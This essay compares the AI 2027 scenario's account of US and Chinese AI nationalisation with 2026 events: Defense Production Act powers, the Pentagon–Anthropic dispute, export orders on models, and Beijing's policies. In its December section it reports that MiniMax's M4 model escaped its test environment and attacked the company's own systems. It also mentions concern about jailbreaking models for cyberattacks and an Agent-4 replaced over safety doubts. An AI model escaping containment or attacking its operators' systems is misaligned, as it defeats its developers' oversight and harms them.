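The transfer adds no new chips, so American companies still hold 70% of the world's compute afterward. OpenBrain's domestic rivals and other American owners start with 50% and lose 30 percentage points. They keep the remaining 20% because it sits in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. The transfer therefore concentrates more of America's compute in one project, as China has already done with its smaller stock.

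The President carries out a version of this plan only in the slowdown ending. By then OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70 times, with the more transparent Safer-1, which speeds it up only 20 times. DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain rebuilds. Officials designed the plan to win the race, but here the extra chips let OpenBrain recover from the delay caused by switching to a safer model.

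The forecasters estimate that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute restores its lead but gives it a much smaller advantage in research speed. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a progress multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, so its algorithmic research is a third faster. Some of that difference may come from American cyberattacks, which by then slow China's progress by 40%.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

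Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. The powers most relevant here are in Title I. The government regularly uses one of them to have companies fill its orders before those of other customers, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. An AI company could therefore have to serve the Pentagon first.

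Title I also lets the President require a capable company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions the President considers necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production this way during the Korean War. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since, and its limits are largely untested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could plausibly make that case for advanced AI chips.

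Officials in the scenario plan to take datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which stretches the law. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president would have to rely on the allocation power instead, and order companies to reserve computing capacity for OpenBrain's defence work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such orders could use up so much compute that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. That would resemble nationalization without a change of ownership. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit such orders, but experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

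Much would depend on whether the government was asking for something that a company already sells. A cloud provider already rents out computing capacity, so an order to rent it to OpenBrain looks like a normal sale on unusual terms. An AI company that uses its chips for its own research could reply that it doesn't offer that service. By default, federal rules let companies reject orders for services they don't provide, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein adds that courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court recently used that principle to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

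*AI 2027* anticipates much of this trouble, warning that the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' CEOs resisted. In its slowdown ending, the CEOs accept token payments and file no lawsuits, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. The transfer in that ending depends at least as much on this bargain as on the Act.

Their consent also saves time. A company that opposed an order would probably obey it, because refusal can be a crime, but ask a court to suspend it. A court can sometimes do so within days. If the case then delayed the transfer of chips to OpenBrain by two months, more than three years of ordinary algorithmic progress would happen in that time at Safer-1's multiplier of 20.

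The scenario also assumes that the Act will still be in force. It lapsed for a time in October and November 2025 before Congress extended it to September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). The bill became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

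A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but restrict the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could narrow the President's discretion. The restriction probably wouldn't stop a determined president in an intelligence explosion, because presidents can declare national emergencies. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence within about five months of getting its rivals' chips, so the limit would come too late to matter.

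### One national project

Some writers expect or discuss a larger government role than a committee at one company. Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, doesn't expect literal nationalization either. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines AI companies and cloud providers more or less voluntarily joining the government in a venture that would work much like the Pentagon's relationship with a big defence contractor. The merger in the slowdown ending is similar, but comes later and under more pressure.

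Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, develop the idea into a "US National Project", and credit earlier versions to Aschenbrenner and to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. In their version, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, build AI it could control, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, consider some of these tasks so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

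One advantage of central control is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that a company may be unable to protect its model weights from a determined state without government help. A government could also protect one project more easily than six. OpenBrain adds guards and closes internet connections after a theft, but China could still steal something useful from a trailing company with weaker security.

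A single project can also slow down more easily. At the start of the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. If OpenBrain stopped for a year, another American company would probably take the lead and face the same choice about whether to trust its models. Once the government has merged the companies, one committee can slow all of them. This is perhaps the best AI safety argument for centralization, but it holds only if the committee wants to slow down.

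Barnett and Scher rate the risks of several approaches. In "Light-Touch", private companies keep developing AI with little regulation. In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, countries work together to build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
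| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Barnett and Scher judge that a national project makes it harder for terrorists to get a dangerous model, but increases the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule. It also doesn't make the AI easier to control if the project is still racing. But they don't regard private development as a safe alternative. They think it is unstable because governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

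The slowdown ending shows how a dangerous concentration of power could arise. After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, and either side could present seizing power as a defence against the other. An executive might reason that the President will soon demand the AIs' personal loyalty, so the company must act first, while a president might reason that nobody elected the CEO, so an executive order is needed to restore democratic authority.

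The committee responds by requiring all its members to approve changes to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules, and by letting every member read the logs of what the others ask the AIs to do. These rules help protect the members from one another but give much less protection to anyone outside the committee.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the easiest choice is the project's own board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project would soon have superintelligence and could disarm other countries, automate most of the economy or stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board might decide to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

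The argument depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it one project can do alone. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government has far more force and can take the company over. A state-run project lacks this check, so getting government control right is more important. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain, but a project that included those countries would face less resistance.

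Forethought therefore prefers a project led by a coalition of democratic governments rather than by the United States alone. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. Members would have fixed voting weights so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The coalition would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate its rules after some years. Countries left out would get large benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty.

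These are weakly held conclusions in a research note that Forethought doesn't plan to develop further, and they concern only the possibility of a world government. Still, one of the note's warnings closely fits *AI 2027*. The note predicts that if a private company gets to AGI first, its government will step in anyway, but hastily and without foreign partners. In the scenario, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee in October 2027, amid a scandal, and gives no seat to any ally.

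Foreign governments would also have reason to fear a successful American project. In the slowdown ending, the transfer of chips makes China increasingly afraid that the US will build a lead China can never overcome. Chinese leaders want both countries to slow down, and they consider war if they can't get an agreement. The President has made it easier for America to slow down, but the US has five times DeepCent's compute, and Beijing can't be sure how the US will use it.

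### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to use several of these powers against Anthropic. The Pentagon had agreed to a contract that prohibited the use of Anthropic's AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions.

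Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company didn't agree by Friday. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a reasonable argument for demanding Claude without the contract's restrictions, because it could say it wanted the same product on different terms. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, because a retrained Claude looks more like a new product and the order might also have violated the company's freedom of speech.

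Senator Elizabeth Warren also criticised the threat, saying that Congress had not passed the Act to help the administration "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea, Lawfare reported. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work, and gave the military six months to stop using its services. The formal notice was much narrower than his announcement, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, a commentary strongly opposed to the Pentagon's action.

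The two measures rested on opposite views of Anthropic. To use the Act, the government would have had to argue that Claude was so necessary to national defence that Anthropic must supply it, whereas the designation treated the company as a danger to the military's supply chain.

The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every AI developer can influence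 its own models, so the majority's reasoning could affect other companies that disagree with the Pentagon.

*AI 2027* anticipated that defence contracts would become a way to control AI companies and that officials would consider using the Defense Production Act. It didn't anticipate that the government would punish a company for insisting on its own restrictions, as happened in the real dispute. In the scenario, OpenBrain tries to win the White House's favour, and the government mostly adds restrictions on what the company may do.

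In the scenario, the courts are also too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to stop OpenBrain. Courts had more influence than that in 2026, when one ruled against the government. But the appeals court took about seven months to rule after Hegseth's announcement. OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-4 in the seven months from February to September 2027, so a court working at that pace would have little influence on which model the company built.

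### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, which it did days after Fable's launch. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos.

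The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards) and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the evidence. The company said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could do the same. It warned that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

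Commerce Department officials and Anthropic then negotiated. On 26 June the department let a limited group use Mythos again, but not Fable (Fortune, 2026). The group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, and Fable returned the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

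So the government got a form of soft nationalization without an oversight board or any new law. It had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market on a Friday evening. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, and Bove points out that investors would worry about another shutdown. Anthropic therefore had good reason to cooperate even where the law didn't require it. OpenAI was under pressure too. Washington asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

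In the scenario, as in reality, officials act on fears about hacking, and the scenario's rule on clearances resembles the real order's ban on foreign employees. But the real order came almost a year earlier than the scenario's rule, and it used export-control law, which the government in the scenario uses mainly against China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

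Anthropic described the order's ban as applying to foreign nationals, so its American employees could apparently keep using the models inside the company. Such an order can remove an AI from public view while it continues to speed up research. In *AI 2027*, the government eventually puts its own people on a committee that makes decisions about internal use, but nothing comparable had happened to Anthropic by July 2026.

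### Powers to block or delay training

When Anthropic protested against the June order, it said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted Congress to create a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This would replace a sudden directive with rules that companies knew beforehand and could challenge.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A court hearing protects a company from arbitrary orders, but this standard may be too strict. The Oversight Committee's evidence against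 Agent-4 was inconclusive in October 2027, and a judge might well have ruled that the danger wasn't imminent.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the June order, this would cover the internal use that drives an intelligence explosion. He still opposes a general pause.

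The scenario's numbers allow a rough estimate of the waiting period's effect. Suppose OpenBrain had to keep Agent-4 out of its research for 90 days from September 2027 and continued at its August multiplier of 25 instead of 50. It would still make about six years of algorithmic progress in that time, instead of twelve, assuming it didn't run into the limits of its methods. The delay would give its safety team three months to study Agent-4 before anyone relied on it to design a successor, but it would also give DeepCent time to catch up.

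Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is among the leading companies and could more easily afford to comply with new rules than a smaller competitor. But the waiting period would also apply to Anthropic's strongest models, and a company that is ahead has the most to lose from a delay that lets others catch up.

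In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies ask for regulation to slow the leader, and the leader uses its influence with the President to prevent it. In reality, by late 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading company, was asking for the government to have the power to delay training, and a presidential adviser was arguing against it. The scenario's President gains control step by step because OpenBrain's contract makes it easy. A real president who wanted the powers Amodei proposed would first have to persuade Congress, and perhaps some White House advisers.

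## How China's leaders are shown waking up to AI, and how that compares with Beijing's conduct

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary can take control of AI companies without a contract or a court ruling, but he doesn't want to until mid-2026. He distrusts software companies and has long wanted China to focus on making physical things and avoid American "post-industrial decadence". His government has tried hard to speed up the semiconductor industry but has given AI developers little support. Then hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits fully to the AI push he had tried to avoid.

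He starts to nationalise AI research. At first the companies only share ideas, because they are busy finishing existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks among their datacentres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. Over about a year, all the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government also sets up a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, which the forecasters describe as the largest nuclear power plant in the world. The zone houses a new datacentre for DeepCent and secure homes and offices that the researchers will eventually move into.

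China now has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The collective uses almost 50% of the country's AI compute. Over 80% of new chips go to the zone, rising to over 90% by the end of the year. Much of the remaining compute runs services such as social networks' recommendation systems or sits in small clusters around the country. Some companies also keep chips they had already ordered for other uses.

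### What centralization buys

In the scenario, China has the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips in mid-2026, twice as many as a year before. Half of those, split equally among five companies, would have given each 300,000, so pooling them lets DeepCent attempt training runs that no Chinese company could manage alone. But OpenBrain already had 2.5 million in late 2025 and was building enough to at least double that during 2026. The zone has enough electricity for what would be the largest single cluster in the world, but China is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it.

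The forecasters' estimate of where China's new chips come from shows a further problem.

| Chips added, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Legal imports | about 1 million | 250,000 |

The smuggled chips are about 2% of the total but provide 30% of the computing power. DeepCent must connect far more chips than an American company would for the same result, and the chips come in several kinds that don't all run the same software, so its training code is more complicated, slower and more likely to fail. The forecasters think effort and testing can mostly fix this, and DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2 to do much of the work within a month or two.

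Pooling resources can't make up for China's weaker models, though. OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its research. The Chinese collective has nothing as good until it steals Agent-2, so it falls behind on algorithms as well as chips.

These figures are hard to check against the real China. In July 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk pointed out in *China's Mythos Moment* that nobody has a confident estimate of the country's AI compute. Satellite images show datacentres, but not which chips are inside or how much of the time they are in use.

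At that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard practitioners describe Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Chinese companies still trained their best models largely on recent Nvidia chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. The scenario's estimate doesn't list rented foreign chips. Beijing couldn't move these chips to Tianwan, and a company that openly joined a state project might lose access to them. A real merger might therefore give DeepCent less compute than the scenario assumes.

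### Beijing's plans for AI

China's actual leaders had taken an interest in AI long before mid-2026. General Secretary Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI in 2018 and called the technology "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". A few months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which many observers regarded as the first Chinese model near the frontier.

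In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to use AI models and agents in science, industry, consumer products and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) also includes AI Plus. Martin Chorzempa, one of the experts in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

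The plan includes a kind of pooling, but its purpose is almost the opposite of that in the scenario, where the General Secretary takes chips away from most of the economy to give them to one developer, DeepCent. The plan aims to make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized companies. It calls for a national network that would send computing jobs to datacentres with spare capacity, and it encourages organisations to rent computing from large cloud providers. Kendra Schaefer explains in the same forum that China's rate of cloud use is only about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, because state-owned companies and government agencies have usually run their own datacentres. These small sites compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently than a large provider could.

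Companies also have more freedom than in the scenario. Under the plan, leading companies are to get "greater autonomy" over how they work on state-funded technology projects. Charles Sun, another contributor to the forum, finds that the government steers companies mainly with money and isn't telling them which models to build. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some datacentres that use Chinese chips.

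*AI 2027* treats the AI push as a defeat for the General Secretary's focus on manufacturing, but Beijing's AI Plus initiative lets Xi pursue both by putting AI in factories. Xi therefore has less reason than the fictional leader to hold back from AI, as that leader does until 2026, or to concentrate everything on one laboratory.

Public statements in late 2026 kept to the same themes. In October, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told foreign business leaders that AI was "a key force driving a new round of technological revolution", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). On 7 December the Politburo put domestic demand and employment first among its economic priorities for 2027, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting on 2027 economic work, Party conduct* (2026). It also asked officials to adapt to and lead the technological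 revolution, but didn't name AI. A secret project wouldn't appear in such an announcement, but leaders preparing the public for a national AI effort would probably have given AI more prominence.

### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with Chinese officials, thinks the United States and China want different things from AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality, in which a general model will one day have a moment of enlightenment and become godlike. He describes Chinese AI as "an experienced and skilled craftsman" who gets better at one trade after another. Di suspects the American breakthrough may never come, and expects the AI investment bubble to burst by 2030. A leader who agreed with him would see no point in racing for superintelligence and would try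 to sell cheap, useful AI to as many countries as possible.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University draws a similar contrast in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. Lu describes the American path as centred on models and China's as a "general-purpose infrastructure path". In Lu's account, China treats AGI as a capability to build into the whole economy, and the state supports several technical approaches because nobody knows which will work. Lu acknowledges that this makes coordination harder and the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict.

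Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that diffusion and AGI are "inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Using AI across the economy brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China capabilities that no foreign government can withhold. Johnson traces the pursuit of AGI through official documents and projects. A 2017 national plan listed general AI among its research goals. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for AGI. The city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai launched a similar programme in April 2025.

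These documents are convincing evidence that Chinese governments pay for AGI research, but weaker evidence of what Xi wants. Johnson calls Xi's April 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" but doesn't quote him using the term AGI in it. Johnson's inference rests partly on the Party's phrase "new generation AI", which the 2017 plan defined broadly enough to include general intelligence. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but the Party may not share the company's ambitions.

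Part of the disagreement is about how to translate one term. The Five-Year Plan encourages the "exploration of development pathways" toward *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Johnson translates this as artificial general intelligence, while Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. Lu writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the plan unless one reads the term as Costigan does. Lu also notes that the 2026 government work report left the term out, and concludes that Beijing considers AGI a worthwhile long-term goal but not an urgent one.

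Even if Johnson is right, Xi differs from the General Secretary in *AI 2027*. AGI is less advanced than superintelligence, and none of the official statements that these writers quote describes AI taking over AI research and speeding up its own development. There is strong evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but little public evidence that its leaders expect an intelligence explosion and are organising the country to win one.

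China could still start an intelligence explosion without its leaders intending to. Graylin found that Chinese AI companies define AGI as "smart enough to do human work". Such an AI could do the work of an AI researcher, so a company with enough chips could automate its own research while officials still thought of AI as a tool for industry. Those officials might also have trouble getting neutral advice because, as one ChinaTalk writer points out, everyone in China with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

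### How Beijing responded to Mythos

Until 2026, China's rules for AI models dealt mostly with the content models might produce. Rules introduced in 2023 require companies to disclose information before and after they release a model, with a focus on prohibited and politically sensitive content. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said in July 2026 that officials still took safety to mean mainly security and control of information, and paid much less attention to AI escaping human control.

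Anthropic's Mythos gave the Chinese government a more urgent concern. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with official discussions who said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of a cybersecurity company that supplies the government, said that China needed its own Mythos.

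In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. Beijing had already ordered Meta in April to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Legal experts at a roundtable in May suggested a tiered system in which developers of basic open models would only have to file paperwork, more advanced models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China or remain secret.

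In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had also started to build a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and false answers. A few days later, Xi gave his first speech at the Shanghai conference. He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and said China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". A leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk was more sceptical, and thought the speech might have been meant mainly for foreigners. He recalled that Xi had presented China as a defender of open trade in 2017 and then put economic pressure on several neighbours over security disputes.

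Chinese companies kept releasing powerful models in the meantime. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 shortly before the conference without any visible government scrutiny. ChinaTalk's staff then considered what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos, which a co-founder of Z.ai had promised by the end of the year. They imagined three outcomes:

- The company releases the model openly, and the government tightens the rules afterwards.
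- Ministries get it first, then trusted companies, and the public eventually gets a weaker version.
- The government keeps the full model for itself indefinitely.

Three of the four writers thought the last outcome least likely, giving it odds of 10 to 20%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, gave it 45%, citing China's history of secret strategic projects. Schneider doubted it mainly because he thought Xi had learned from cracking down on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs by itself. In *AI 2027*, the American President's advisers oppose nationalization on similar grounds, but the scenario shows nobody in Beijing making that argument to the General Secretary.

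By October the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology itself or deployed it on foreign servers. Days later, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models openly and license them abroad. It said companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

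The Chinese controls cover transfers of model weights, whereas the American order on Mythos and Fable in June stopped foreigners from using the models at all. Weights are more important to control because a company can cut off an online customer but can't recall weights that someone has already downloaded. Beijing also chose to license transfers instead of banning them. In July, the heads of Chinese AI companies had told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to keep their weights private, which seemed to contradict the Reuters report. One explanation, suggested by the October rules, is that officials wanted a say in which models left the country but weren't trying to end open release.

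In December the companies themselves became more cautious. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax's new M4 model had broken published encryption schemes and found serious flaws in widely used software. The model had also shown it could escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to selected research institutions in China. DeepSeek published stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. This most resembles ChinaTalk's second outcome, although in this account the companies are the ones restricting access, and a state newspaper has reason to present them as responsible.

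Officials in Beijing reacted to Mythos much as those in Washington did, recognising it as a hacking weapon and turning to export controls. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing in DigiChina's forum, says China generally practises "trigger-based regulation", in which the government lets a technology develop and steps in quickly once a concrete danger appears. In both countries, faster research inside a company would be a much less visible trigger than a hacking tool.

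### What Chinese media left out of *AI 2027*

Chinese readers could find *AI 2027* within a day of its publication. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, most of them from 4 to 7 April 2025: one article in a mainstream outlet, one forum discussion, two videos and five blog posts. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more.

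The mainstream article appeared on Sina Finance and The Paper, two outlets with large audiences. Its timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to the last months of human control in December 2027, but it leaves out China entirely, including DeepCent, the theft of Agent-2 and the race. Other items had similar omissions. Someone posted 46 minutes of an interview with two of the forecasters, with Chinese subtitles, but left out the later parts, including one on the race with China. A blogger who called *AI 2027* science fiction was able to describe the theft and even Taiwan, but the post had only 24 views two weeks later.

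The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread got about 155,000 views. Many users objected to what they saw as anti-China bias, and some thought the forecasters wanted to influence American policy. A blogger on Tencent News repeated the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and asked whether it hadn't already done so.

The researchers suggest that changes in censorship could show how seriously Beijing takes AGI. If AGI became a security priority, they would expect the government to block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow fewer views at home and promote an official message. In April 2025 the scenario's website was still accessible in China without special software, even though one of its endings includes a democratic revolution there. This might mean the leadership didn't yet consider AGI a security matter. But the researchers note that censors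 care most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and most of this AGI material had a tiny audience.

The cuts are even weaker evidence about China's leaders. A cautious writer, an editor or an official could have removed China from the mainstream article, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Chinese writers often avoid politically sensitive subjects without being told to. The study also covers only the first few days, more than a year before Beijing's response to Mythos. It doesn't establish whether any official read the scenario. It mostly shows what Chinese writers felt safe publishing about a race.

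### A late forecast or a wrong one

In December 2026 MiniMax and DeepSeek were still separate companies with their own models, and there was no public sign of a national merger or a protected zone at Tianwan. *AI 2027* had therefore missed its date. The merger might only be late, but China's leaders might instead have a different plan, and then a later date wouldn't fix the forecast.

The scenario leaves plenty of room for delay. Its merger takes about a year, so even on schedule it would finish only around mid-2027. If politics also ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rate the AI Futures Project measured early in 2026, the General Secretary would change his mind around March 2027. China has also taken some steps in the scenario's direction. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, and central and local governments want shares in other start-ups. The Straits Times has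 reported that China extended travel restrictions to top AI researchers at private companies.

China could also be hiding a project. Irene Zhang notes that China kept its early nuclear weapons programme secret and built whole cities in remote regions to conceal defence industries. An AI model would be easier to hide than a factory. But she thinks it would be difficult to staff a project secretly, because China has few star AI researchers and they form a close circle. If all the best ones moved to Tianwan, as they do in the scenario, their colleagues would probably notice.

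Beijing's reasons for its policies fit the scenario less well. The fictional General Secretary acts because he believes AGI will decide the contest with America. A government that believed this would have little reason to let DeepSeek publish its models for anyone to download, or to spread scarce chips among many users. Kristy Loke, who writes with Graylin and Triolo, argues that Xi, by emphasizing openness, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Beijing introduced the 2026 controls mostly in response to hacking and the loss of Chinese technology to foreigners.

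China's top leaders took an interest in AI earlier than the scenario predicts, and state control of the companies may still come. But the scenario's picture of a leader who gives up manufacturing to race for AGI looks wrong so far, and not only in its timing. That judgement would have to change if Beijing moved chips from commercial services to a single developer, or if rival companies stopped publishing their models and began sharing unreleased weights with one another. Until something like that happens, an American president who treats DeepCent as a description of China would be racing against a project that nobody has shown to exist.

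## What turns two national efforts into a race

Two national AI efforts become a race when each government moves faster, or accepts more danger, because of what the other is doing. Heavy spending by both countries is not enough. A race becomes likely under four conditions: both leaders believe that a small lead in AI brings decisive military power, the trailing country is close enough to catch up, each side can see some of the other's progress, and neither trusts the other to stop. *AI 2027* has all four in place by August 2027. The real United States and China met only some of them in late 2026.

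### Belief, distance, visibility and trust

In the *AI 2027* scenario, American defence officials ask in August 2027 whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Chinese leaders conclude that a small gap in AI today will become a critical military gap tomorrow. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* finds that such beliefs assume both that automated research turns a small lead in AI into a huge one and that a huge lead lets one country dominate all the others.

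The reviewer doubts that AI would speed up research as much as the scenario assumes, or that it would give one country a decisive advantage. An AI that codes better than any human might make research only 1.2 to 3 times as fast, against 4 times in the scenario, because researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A country with new AI weapons would also still face nuclear deterrence. But the reviewer accepts that leaders could start an arms race merely because they thought a decisive advantage was possible.

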